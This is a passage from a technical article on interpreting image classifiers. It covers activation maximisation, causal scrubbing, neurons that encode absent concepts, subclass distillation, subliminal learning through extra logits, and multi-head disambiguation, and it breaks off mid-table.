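Here x is the image and c is the hint, whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Brightness on the stroke of the "1" raises the score, and brightness anywhere else lowers it. Class 0 contains the images that score between −17,305 and −7,762. This rule matches the network's answer for 96.2 per cent of the images. The network misclassifies more than 4 per cent of the test set, so a simple rule might not be able to match it much better.

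Casper's own rule used a different measure, the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of two images. Images at a small or large distance from the hint were in class 1 and those at a medium distance in class 0. The two rules are nearly the same. If x also runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel of the hint is purely black or white, then

Σ_k |x_k − c_k| = Σ_k c_k − 2 s(x)

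The first term on the right is a constant, so a high score means a small distance. Only the grey pixels at the edges of the stroke can make the two measures disagree.

The formula also explains the "0" at the tip of the left arm. A broad "0" has plenty of white around the place where the "1" would be and none on it, so it is about as close to an inverted "1" as a handwritten digit can get. "Like a 1" is a loose description, because the rule also puts a completely black image in class 1. Such an image has a score of 0, which is above the upper limit for class 0. Most digits have so much white in the wrong places that the black image is closer to the hint than they are.

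### Testing the explanation

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the "1", 31 that detect its inverse and 121 that do nothing useful. To test this, they ablated (switched off) each group of detectors and checked how the predictions changed.

They first tried to switch off the inverse detectors by setting their activations to zero, but this moved almost every image into class 1. The group's contribution to the logit difference was negative when it detected nothing, so zero was above its resting level and did not mean "nothing detected". This is slightly puzzling, because the published description of the network puts rectified linear units, which can't output negative values, after the 200 neurons. Perhaps the network leaves out the rectification at this layer.

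They then replaced each activation with the lowest value it had for any image in the dataset. They also divided the images into those more like the "1" and those more like its inverse. Switching off the "1" detectors reduced agreement with the original predictions to 50 per cent for the images on the "1" side and hardly affected the others. Switching off the inverse detectors did the reverse. One would expect 50 per cent agreement if the network now put every image on the affected side into class 0, since about half of them belonged there already.

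The last test was causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced as a way to check explanations of networks. The method works out which activations could be swapped between inputs without changing the network's behaviour if the explanation is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that only detects whether the input is even. Replacing its activation with one from another even input should leave the output the same. If part of the network is irrelevant according to the explanation, its activations are replaced with those from any random input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the original performance remains.

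In the digit classifier, the replacements for each image were as follows:

- The 121 useless neurons took their activations from a random image.
- If the image was not in the group that resembles the "1", the 48 "1" detectors took their activations from any other image outside that group.
- If it was in the group, they took them from an image with a similar score.
- The 31 inverse detectors followed the same procedure with the group that resembles the inverse.

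After all these swaps, the network gave 93 to 94 per cent of the images the same label as before. This share fell below 93 per cent only when "similar" images could differ in score by more than 1 per cent. That drop makes sense if the detectors respond by degrees, because an image that activates them weakly can't replace one that activates them strongly. The explanation still doesn't account for about 6 per cent of the predictions.

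Redwood Research prefers swapping in real activations because zeros or averages can push a network into states that never occur with real inputs, as zero does in the digit classifier. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise lists the replacement value among the choices that affect the outcome of such experiments. Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages, and argues that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so they are unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. The paper also concedes that its explanations don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The 93 per cent for the digit classifier seems respectable by comparison, although the digit classifier is a far simpler network.

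A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is the right one. In an example from *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to two explanations with the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate steps. Causal scrubbing could hardly distinguish Casper's distance from Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's score, since both put the images in almost the same order. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that the method relies heavily on the hypothesis and can misidentify correlated features. One such feature here is the total amount of white, because thin digits tend to have high scores and thick ones low scores. The maximising images of the single neurons are useful evidence here, because a neuron that measured only the amount of white would produce an evenly bright or dark image, without the outline of a "1".

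Casper confirmed the rule, called the solution thorough, and found the causal scrubbing its most compelling evidence. He regretted giving the picture as a hint, since one person had used it to find the rule just by playing with the model. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. But they used it both to recognise the right arm and to construct the left one, so the case is weaker evidence for what they could have found from maximising images alone.

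### Two outputs and three kinds of image

The classifier has two output neurons but sorts images into three kinds. Class 1 is a union of two opposite concepts, and class 0 has no concept of its own. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed that every important neuron raised the logit difference when active, so none detected something typical of class 0. They found this unusual, because one would expect some neurons to support each class, and suggested that class 0 might be "just everything else".

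A made-up version with two hidden neurons shows why maximising an output can miss both facts. Let s be the resemblance to the "1", now measured from the middle of class 0, so that s is 3 for a perfect "1" and −3 for a perfect inverse. One hidden neuron has the activation max(0, s) and the other has max(0, −s), so their activations sum to |s|. The class-1 logit is (|s| − 1)/2 and the class-0 logit is its negative, so the logit difference is |s| − 1.

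| Image | s | "1" detector | Inverse detector | Class-0 logit | Class-1 logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect "1" | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.269 |
| Perfect inverse | −3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.881 |

A search that maximises the class-1 logit ends at the "1" if the starting image has s = 0.1, and at its inverse if the starting image has s = −0.1. Both results are correct, high-probability examples of class 1. But someone who saw only the "1" would predict that its inverse belongs to class 0, when it is an equally good example of class 1. Averaging the two images doesn't help, because the average has s = 0 and belongs to class 0.

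Maximising the logit difference instead doesn't solve this problem, because it still combines the two arms into one number.

In the real network, the search on the logit difference didn't produce either shape cleanly. Different parts of the image may have developed towards different arms, as Nguyen and colleagues suspected happens with ImageNet units that have several facets. That can't be the whole explanation, since the searches on the separate arms also gave unclear results. Searches from several starting images might find both kinds of class-1 image, but only if those starting images lie on both sides of the corner.

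Running more searches doesn't help with class 0. In the made-up version, every image with s = 0 has the same class-0 logit, the highest possible, whether it shows a "4", a "7" or nothing. With a penalty on large pixel values, the search returns the plainest of these images. That image correctly excites neither detector, but it doesn't show the two shapes that would have changed the label. It also doesn't show that the logit of 0.5 comes from a constant. In the real network, the resting level of the inverse detectors plays part of the constant's role, because it lowers the logit difference when there is nothing to detect.

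### Encoded absences

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight on something that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation for when the concept is missing. The positive activation can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a bias. By this definition, the class-0 output in the made-up digit classifier encodes the absence of both the "1" and its inverse.

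Ordinary activation maximisation removes the unwanted concept from the image, so it can't show what the concept is. Attribution maps can miss it too, because they mark only what is present in a picture, and pictures of a class usually lack the concepts that count against it. Hesse and colleagues therefore add to both methods. They search for the image that minimises a neuron's activation, measured before any rectification cuts off the negative values. They also use what they call non-target attribution, which means computing attribution maps for a class on pictures of other classes and looking for negative areas. They acknowledge that the algorithms are not new. *Feature Visualization* had already shown minimising images in 2017, but did not treat them as a way to find absences.

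The simplest demonstration is a hand-built network based on a model of how fruit flies detect motion. It receives two consecutive frames and has one hidden channel for left-to-right motion, L, and one for right-to-left motion, R. The first output is L − R, which is high for motion to the right only. The second is 0.5L + 0.5R, for motion in both directions. Both the usual attribution map and the patch that most excites the first output show only motion to the right. The patch that least excites the first output shows motion to the left, and so do the negative areas of the non-target map.

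Comparing the outputs explains the decision more fully. The first output minus the second is 0.5L − 1.5R, so motion to the right counts against the second output in the comparison, even though it raises that output's activation. Maximising or minimising the second output alone would not reveal this.

Hesse and colleagues also trained a small network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. Every image had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and half of the images also had a green one. The output for "no green" learned a positive weight on the other colours and a negative weight on green. The patches that activated this output most contained only the other colours, while those that activated it least contained the green pixel.

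The output for "green" had also learned a negative weight on the other colours, although their number doesn't help predict the label. Hesse and colleagues note this but don't explain it. A likely reason is that they built the network without biases. Some other colours are always present, so their pixels can replace the missing bias and keep the logit difference negative until a green pixel appears.

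When two outputs mirror each other like these, minimising one logit is the same as maximising the other, so an ordinary maximising image for "green" would also have shown the green pixel. Minimising does help the researchers correctly read the "no green" output, which otherwise looks like a detector of red and blue. In the digit classifier, minimising the class-0 logit would repeat the class-1 search, with its two opposite answers. It would be better to collect the real images with the lowest class-0 logits, much as Hesse and colleagues collect several of the patches that least excite each channel. The lowest-ranked digits should include both "1"s and broad "0"s.

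### Absences in ImageNet classifiers

Minimising an ImageNet logit is not equivalent to maximising any other single logit, so it can reveal more. Hesse and colleagues studied the last layer before the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel or neuron, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each and measured the average activation again.

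| Classifier | No patch | Least exciting patch | Random patch | Most exciting patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

The least exciting patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These counts are less surprising given how easy the definition is to satisfy. Any neuron with a useful negative weight would qualify, like the horse unit in the made-up network with the zebra, which encodes the absence of stripes because it has a weight of −1 on them. The size of the drop is more informative, especially in the two convolutional networks, where one small patch removed most of the activation.

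The patches often came from classes that are easy to confuse. In ResNet-50, a channel that supports "Border collie" had least exciting patches from Leonbergers, another dog breed. An image that maximises the channel would show parts of a Border collie and leave out the Leonberger. Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of the eight patches for each illustration, and note that this can make a channel look more consistent than it is. The full sets show that some channels encode the absence of several concepts.

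Hesse and colleagues also tested whether absences affect the final label. For each photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the photograph's border. The label changed for 84 per cent of the photographs, against 8 per cent with random patches. But a patch can also add ordinary evidence for another class, as when one showing part of a Leonberger raises the Leonberger logit. When they prevented the patches from increasing any neuron's activation, the label changed for 8.2 per cent, against 3.5 per cent with random patches. Suppression alone therefore had a much smaller effect, though they consider this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches to suppress only one channel.

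### A shortcut that moved to the other output

Missing an encoded absence can matter in practice. In a public collection of skin photographs, benign (harmless) lesions often appear next to colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to rely on the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated the problem by adding a patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. An existing remedy adds a penalty to the loss whenever the attribution map for the correct class marks the patch. Hesse and colleagues compared this remedy with a version that also applies the penalty to the other class's map. The table gives the average accuracy on benign and malignant lesions.

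| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, no penalty | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Patches, penalty on the correct class | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Patches, penalty on both classes | 89% | 59% | 81% |
| No patches | – | – | 81% |

With the penalty on the correct class, the network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17 per cent of those with one. Only benign training images had patches, so the penalty restricted only the benign logit. The patch could still lower the malignant logit, which changes the logit difference just as much as raising the benign one. Non-target maps showed this directly, because the patch appeared as a negative area in the map for "malignant".

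Penalising both maps raised the figure from 17 to 43 per cent, so a patch still caused the network to miss more than half of the malignant lesions. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalty successfully removes the bias, because the network's accuracy on images without patches matches that of a network that never saw a patch. But that accuracy doesn't measure how the network reacts to a patch, and the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty to do well on images without patches.

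The algebra of two outputs suggests a more direct penalty, on the attribution map for the logit difference. It would prevent the patch from favouring either class through either logit, but would not penalise equal effects on both logits. Hesse and colleagues did not try this penalty.

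## Classifiers with more output neurons than labels

In the digit classifier with the secret rule, one output neuron had to represent two opposite shapes. A classifier can instead have several output neurons for each class, which might make individual neurons easier to interpret. But the labels don't determine which concepts each of a class's neurons should represent. An output layer can also contain neurons that weren't trained on any label, and these can still carry information about the classes.

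### Several units for one class

*Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) used several output units per class to improve the training of small networks. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger, trained one (the teacher). The probabilities of the wrong classes help the student because they show which kinds of picture the teacher treats as similar. A two-class teacher provides only one number per picture, so the student learns little beyond the label. Müller and colleagues therefore had the teacher come up with its own subclasses within each class during training.

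Each class i has several output units, numbered k. One softmax turns the logits of all the units into probabilities, and the probability of a class is the sum over its units:

P_ik = e^(z_ik) / Σ_j Σ_l e^(z_jl)

p_i = Σ_k P_ik

The loss is −log p_y, as before, where y is the correct class. With two classes, the prediction depends on

d = log Σ_k e^(z_1k) − log Σ_k e^(z_0k)

which takes the place of the logit difference. Each of the two terms is close to the highest logit in its class when that logit is well above the rest. A picture can therefore belong to a class by strongly activating any one of its units.

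This would suit the secret labelling rule. Let s again be the resemblance to the "1", with s = 3 for a perfect "1" and s = −3 for its inverse. Class 1 could have two output units, A and B, with logits s and −s, and class 0 could have one unit whose logit is always 2. Maximising A would then produce the "1" from any starting image, and maximising B would produce the inverse.

### Why the labels leave the division open

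The labels don't favour that arrangement, because the loss contains only the sum of the probabilities in a class. Any other pair of logits with the same Σ_k e^(z_k) gives the same loss. The table shows the logits of A and B under three arrangements that make the same predictions.

| Image | One shape each | A does everything | Identical units | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect "1" | 3 and −3 | 3.00 and −20 | 2.31 and 2.31 | 0.73 |
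| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0.69 and −20 | 0 and 0 | 0.21 |
| Perfect inverse | −3 and 3 | 3.00 and −20 | 2.31 and 2.31 | 0.73 |

In the last two arrangements, a search on A could end at either shape depending on where it starts, as it could with a single class-1 neuron.

Training on labels alone tends towards the arrangement in which one unit does everything. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of unit k in the correct class is

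∂L/∂z_yk = −(1 − p_y) · P_yk / p_y

so the units of the class share the upward push in proportion to their current probabilities. If two units have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the first gets a push of 0.4 and the second a push of 0.1. A unit that is ahead on most pictures of its class gets further ahead, and the others may never come into use. Müller and colleagues observed such "dead" units.

They added a loss that rewards the network for responding differently to different pictures. Apart from a constant, it is

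L_aux = (1/n) Σ_a log Σ_b e^(v_a · v_b / T)

Here a and b run over the n pictures in a training batch, and T is a fixed number. The vector v_a lists all the logits for picture a, rescaled so that larger logits alone don't lower the loss. The product v_a · v_b is high when two pictures produce the same pattern of logits, so the loss falls when the patterns differ. In practice, the network lowers the loss by spreading the pictures of each class over several units.

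This loss doesn't specify which pictures belong together either. Dividing a class into bright and dark pictures might satisfy the loss just as well as dividing it into cats and airplanes. Any match with human categories must come from the network and the data, probably because pictures of the same kind of object already produce similar activations in the penultimate layer.

### How well the invented units matched known classes

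To measure the match, Müller and colleagues used datasets whose two labels combine known subclasses. They made CIFAR-2x5 by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups, one of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the other of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They trained a 20-layer ResNet with five units per group, using only the group labels. They then paired each unit with one of the original classes, choosing the pairing that gave the highest accuracy.

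| Output layer and training | Accuracy on two groups | Accuracy on ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-class output | 94.3% | – |
| Ten units, group labels only | 94.2% | 39.3% |
| Ten units, group labels and extra loss | 94.2% | 64.6% |
| Ten units, all ten labels | 95.6% | 93.5% |

Guessing the subclass within a known group would give about 20 per cent on ten classes. The extra loss raised the match from 39.3 to 64.6 per cent without changing the accuracy on the two groups. So two classifiers can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how well their output units match things people can name.

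The main problem with the network trained without the extra loss was unused units. The spread of its predictions over the ten units was 1.87 bits, equivalent to using 3.7 units equally often. Each original class makes up a tenth of the pictures, so a classifier that used only four units could get at most 40 per cent right. With the extra loss, the spread was 3.19 bits, equivalent to using about nine units equally often.

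Even then, more than a third of the pictures were assigned to the wrong unit. In the best of three runs, which reached 70.2 per cent accuracy, most errors were among cats, birds and deer, and the other units corresponded well to their classes. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of almost 5 points, so how the pictures are divided among the units depends partly on the random start.

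CIFAR-2x5 was an easier task because the number of units was exactly right. For a harder test, the researchers trained a network to label celebrity photographs as male or female, with ten units per class. Some units matched attributes the network had never received as labels. For instance, blond hair was much more common among the pictures that activated certain units than in the class as a whole. But as with lawn mowers and grass, the units may be responding to something else these photographs share.

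The invented units helped the students. A small network (AlexNet) reached 89.1 per cent accuracy on the two CIFAR groups without distillation, 90.1 per cent with ordinary distillation and 91.4 per cent when it copied all ten units. Its accuracy was about the same, 91.3 per cent, when it was trained on the ten true labels.

A further experiment used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The student learned only how the teacher divided the probability within each group of five units, using a separate softmax for each group, and never received the class labels or the teacher's class probabilities. Its error rate on the two classes was still 2.06 per cent, compared with 1.57 per cent for a student trained on the labels. Müller and colleagues call this surprising and compare it to an earlier experiment, in which a student learned to recognise the digit 3 without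 seeing any examples of it.

The conservation law for output weights suggests an explanation. Each group has its own softmax, so under plain gradient descent the law applies to each group separately, and each group's average logit should stay roughly constant. For a picture of a 3, the teacher probably gives nearly all the probability in the 0–4 group to one unit and spreads it more evenly in the other group. Suppose the student's logits are 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 in the first group and all zero in the second. Both groups have an average of 0, but the first group gets 92 per cent of the total probability. The class can then be inferred from how uneven the logits are within each group, which can't be seen from any single unit.

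### Useful units without names

A later comparison found that units can help a student without corresponding to anything nameable. Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, kept an ordinary teacher and invented the subclasses afterwards. For each class, their method (LELP) applies principal component analysis to the teacher's penultimate activations, then randomly rotates the resulting directions so that they carry similar amounts of variation. An activation's position along each rotated direction becomes a subclass logit, and a softmax over these logits divides the teacher's class probability among the subclasses. The class probabilities stay the same, which again shows how freely one can choose the division.

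The researchers gave each class in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 one of two labels, depending on whether the class number was odd or even. They tried three teacher-student pairs on each dataset. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | Ordinary distillation | Best other existing method | Subclass distillation | LELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-92, ResNet-56 | 95.75 | 96.53 | 96.44 | 96.71 |
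| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-92, MobileNet | 92.91 | 93.31 | 93.76 | 93.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger MobileNet, MobileNet | 92.79 | 92.81 | 92.77 | 93.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-92, ResNet-56 | 72.87 | 79.14 | 79.23 | 79.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-92, MobileNet | 72.16 | 72.53 | 73.90 | 75.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Larger MobileNet, MobileNet | 71.45 | 71.99 | 70.60 | 72.38 |

(The "best other existing method" is the best result in each row among those that don't invent subclasses, including ordinary distillation.)

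Subclass distillation did worse than LELP in all six cases. It was the best of the existing methods in three of them, but with the two MobileNets on CIFAR-100 it did worse than ordinary distillation. Its teacher scored 71.53 per cent there, against 72.63 for the ordinary teacher, so the invented subclasses may not be the cause. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair because the teachers differ. They also trained the students without true labels, whereas Müller and colleagues usually combined true labels with the teacher's outputs.

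The random rotation in LELP makes it unlikely that any one unit stands for a nameable part of its class. Clustering the teacher's activations might seem more likely to produce nameable groups, but students trained that way did worse than those trained with LELP. Real categories were still the most useful on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-56 trained on all 100 original labels reached more than 86 per cent on the two-way task. But a student's good performance is not evidence that the teacher's invented units stand for nameable parts of a class.

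### Maximising an invented unit

Müller and colleagues illustrate each unit with the pictures that activate it. They do not report any activation maximisation, so we can only infer what it would show.

The choice of quantity would matter more than with one unit per class. The log-probability of a unit has two parts:

log P_ik = log p_i + log (P_ik / p_i)

The first is the log-probability of the class, and the second is the logarithm of the unit's share of that probability. For the unit that matched trucks in CIFAR-2x5, maximising the log-probability of the unit should give an image that sets trucks apart from all nine other kinds of object. Maximising the unit's share would give an image that sets trucks apart only from dogs, frogs, horses and ships. An automobile might then do almost as well as a truck, because the automobile unit belongs to the other class and doesn't affect the share.

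Maximising the log-probability of the whole class would favour whichever subclass had the highest probability at the start. The gradient weights each unit by its current share of the class's probability, so a starting image that slightly resembles a frog would probably become a frog. Maximising one unit at a time should avoid this, provided the network has divided the class among its units. A unit that responds to cats, birds and deer would still need a separate search for each animal.

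If the truck unit's maximising image shows a road, one can use the example pictures to check whether trucks without roads also activate the unit. Repeating the search on several training runs would also help, since the labels allow a different division each time.

### Output neurons that no label trained

Researchers have also studied output neurons that play no part in the classification. Alex Cloud and colleagues included such an experiment in their 2025 research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up abilities or preferences from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) summarises the experiment. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits with ten ordinary logits, and the student learned to copy only the teacher's three additional logits. The student then classified over 50 per cent of the test digits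 correctly.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random starts. Each time, the procedure was as follows:

1. Create a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 output units, and make two identical copies.
2. Train one copy, the teacher, on 50,000 labelled digits. The softmax and the loss include only the ten class logits.
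3. Generate 60,000 images of random noise and compute the teacher's three extra logits for each.
4. Train the other copy, the student, to match the softmax of those three logits on the noise images.
5. Test the student's ten class logits on real digits.

The student's training includes no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's class logits. The softmax also removes the shared part of the extra logits, so each noise image supplies only two independent numbers. Even so, the students classified 55.28 per cent of the digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 per cent across random starts.

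### Why the extra logits depend on the digit

Let h(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer. The class logits are Wh(x) and the extra logits are Vh(x), where each row of W or V contains the weights of one output neuron. The extra logits don't appear in the teacher's loss, so V receives no gradient and keeps its random starting values. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) confirmed this in a version of the experiment without weight decay. But training changes h(x), because the hidden layers learn features that separate the digits. The extra logits are randomly weighted sums of those features.

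In a made-up example, one hidden neuron responds to loops and another to vertical strokes. The first extra logit is half the sum of their activations, and the second is half the loop activation minus half the stroke activation.

| Digit | Loop | Stroke | First extra logit | Second extra logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

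The first logit can't separate a 0 from a 1, and the second can't separate a 9 from a 5. Together they identify all four digits, although neither detects any of them on its own.

Chauhan and Shah estimated how much information three extra logits in a real network jointly contain about the digit. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits, and the three logits contained about 1.89 bits. In principle, that is enough to classify up to 78.5 per cent of the digits correctly. Some of this information may not come from training, since even random features differ between a 0 and a 1. Measuring the same logits in an untrained network would show how much training added.

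More extra logits preserve more information from the hidden layer. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied the number of extra logits from 1 to 100 in a smaller network with 100 hidden neurons. The student's accuracy rose steeply with the first few extra logits and levelled off between about five and ten. This fits the view that the information is spread across the extra logits, though the experiment measures what a student can learn from them, not what each one contains.

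### Why the student learns to recognise digits

The student learns to use the information in the extra logits for its class logits, even though the class logits receive no training. The explanation depends on the shared starting weights, because the presence of that information isn't enough to explain the result.

Call these θ, and let Δ be the total change that training made to the teacher's weights. For a noise image, let J be the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each extra logit. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra logits differ from the student's by about JΔ. Suppose the student reduces half the squared difference by gradient descent with step size η. Its first step is then ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

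Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The student is trained to match three numbers on a noise image, but this changes its weights partly in the way that learning digits changed the teacher's.

Li and colleagues extend this argument to the class logits. They consider a teacher that has taken one training step on one digit, and show that, to a first approximation, the student's first step can't raise the loss on that digit. Real training takes many steps on many digits, and the student's weights move away from the starting point. Li and colleagues argue that the resulting errors average out while the useful part accumulates, but they assume this about the errors rather than prove it.

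Kitkana and Arora tested the many-step case. At each step, they compared the gradient for copying the extra logits with the gradient for classifying digits. The cosine between the two was positive in 78 per cent of steps but averaged only 0.0075 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). When they removed the overlap from every step in which it was positive, the student's digit accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, but the student copied the extra logits just as well as before. A network can therefore reproduce these outputs on noise without learning to classify digits, so agreement between two networks' extra logits is not evidence that both can do the task.

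The learning takes place in the hidden layers. When Li and colleagues froze the hidden layer and trained only the extra units' weights, accuracy stayed at 8.37 per cent. When they froze all the output weights instead, it reached 73.11 per cent, nearly the 75.16 per cent of the full experiment. (These networks had 20 extra logits, which helps to explain why they did better than those with three.)

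### Who can read the extra logits

Li and colleagues also trained a student whose starting weights differed from the teacher's. It classified 9.52% of the digits correctly, which is no better than guessing. This suggests, with some qualifications, that only a network with the teacher's starting weights can learn from the extra logits.

The 1.89 bits that Chauhan and Shah measured did not depend on any student. Anyone with the teacher and some labelled digits could record the three logits for each digit and learn which combinations go with which label. The shared start matters when the student has no labels.

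Chauhan and Shah separated the two conditions by averaging the extra logits of several teachers with different starting weights. The averaged logits contained between 1.84 and 2.00 bits of information about the digit with one, two, three and five teachers, but the student's accuracy fell from 64.3 per cent with one teacher to 34.8 with two and 19.8 with five. A single teacher trained with a large step size classified 94.8 per cent of digits correctly, and its extra logits still contained 1.79 bits, but its weights had moved so far from the shared starting weights that the student's accuracy was 10.4 per cent.

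Not all of the starting weights have to be the same. When Chauhan and Shah drew new random weights for only the three extra units, accuracy fell from 64.3 to 38.0 per cent. With new weights for all 13 output units, it fell to 9.3 per cent. This makes sense because nothing trains the student's class units, so they can give correct answers only if the hidden layer's features suit their existing weights.

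For the same reason, a score of 10 per cent doesn't prove that a student with different initial weights has learned nothing about digits. Its hidden layer might have learned useful features that its class units combine at random. Training a new output layer on a few labelled digits, and comparing it with one trained on the student's initial network, would show whether the hidden layer had learned such features.

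Researchers disagree about whether a teacher and student must start from the same weights when both are language models. In those experiments, the student typically trains on text from a teacher with some preference, such as a favourite animal, and acquires the preference although the text never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the starting weights must match. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, and even with different sizes, designs and pretraining texts. Perhaps models trained on large amounts of text develop similar enough features without a shared start, an opportunity the small digit networks don't have. The mechanism may also differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains the effect in language models as a constant shift in the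 activations. Training only the biases of the digit network can produce such shifts, but it left the student near 10 per cent.

### Maximising an extra unit

None of these digit experiments included activation maximisation, so we can again only infer its results. In the made-up example, maximising the first extra logit would give an image with both a loop and a stroke, perhaps something like a 9. Someone might then call the unit a 9 detector, even though it responds to a 9 because of a random combination of two features and no label ever connected it with that digit.

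A real extra unit combines hundreds of hidden neurons with random weights, so its maximising image would probably mix parts of several digits. This image should also change with the random initialisation, while the image for the class unit "3" should contain parts of a 3 every time, so comparing several training runs would be a simple way to detect an extra unit. Comparing the unit's images from before and after training is also useful. Training doesn't change the extra unit's own weights, so if the search is the same, any difference between the two images must come from the hidden layers.

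The student matches a softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits, so a search for what it copies should maximise the difference between two extra logits rather than a single logit. There is no reason to expect even that difference to correspond to a digit.

One could look for a particular digit, such as 3, by using labelled pictures to find the weighted sum of the extra logits that best separates 3s from other digits, then optimising an image to maximise that sum. With three extra logits this may work poorly, because three logits can't preserve everything that distinguishes ten digits. With ten or twenty, the image might start to resemble a 3. That would show that the logits jointly carry information about 3s, but not that any one of them detects 3s, because the combination was chosen using labelled pictures.

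## Two outputs trained to read ambiguous labels differently

In subclass distillation, the labels don't specify how several output units should divide a class. Labels can also be ambiguous about what the class is. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier can fit the labels perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to introduce a method called DivDis, which gives one network two or more heads, or separate output layers that each make a prediction. Training fits all the heads to the same labels but also encourages them to disagree on unlabelled pictures.

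Two heads make separate decisions, so for a picture of a cow on sand, one head can output "cow" and the other "camel", even though both classified every training picture correctly. The two units of a single softmax can't disagree this way, because their logit difference gives only one decision.

### Why the labels can't choose

Two numbers describe each picture: a is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and b is 1 for a grass background and −1 for sand. A head with weights (u, v) computes the logit ua + vb, and the sigmoid turns it into the probability of "cow". In the labelled pictures a always equals b, so the logit is (u + v)a and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Heads with weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all give the correct label a probability of 0.982, but their logits for a cow on sand are 4, −4 and 0.

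Nothing in ordinary training separates the two features. The gradients for u and v are identical on every labelled picture, so if the weights start equal they stay equal, and training produces roughly (2, 2). Training several networks independently doesn't help much either. When Lee and colleagues tried this on a small task with three equally good features, each network used a roughly equal mix of all three. Networks trained on photographs often rely more on whichever feature is simplest to learn, which may well be the background.

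### The loss in DivDis

DivDis needs a second set of pictures without labels, in which the animal and the background don't always match. Its loss has three parts:

L = Σ_i L_i + λ₁ Σ_(i≠j) I_ij + λ₂ Σ_i R_i

L_i is the usual cross-entropy loss of head i on the labelled pictures. I_ij is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other:

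I_12 = Σ_r Σ_s P(r, s) log [ P(r, s) / (P₁(r) P₂(s)) ]

P(r, s) is the probability that head 1 gives to label r times the probability that head 2 gives to label s, averaged over the unlabelled pictures. P₁(r) and P₂(s) are each head's average probabilities for those labels. If the predictions are statistically independent, P(r, s) equals P₁(r)P₂(s) and the mutual information is zero.

The last part, R_i, compares a head's average prediction with the expected share of each label, such as the share in the labelled pictures. It grows if the head gives nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same label.

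Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures, and each head assigns probability 1 to its answer for every picture. The table gives both penalties for four pairs of heads.

| Predictions on the unlabelled pictures | Mutual information | Penalty for unbalanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads follow the background | 0.69 | 0 |
| One follows the background, the other always gives the opposite answer | 0.69 | 0 |
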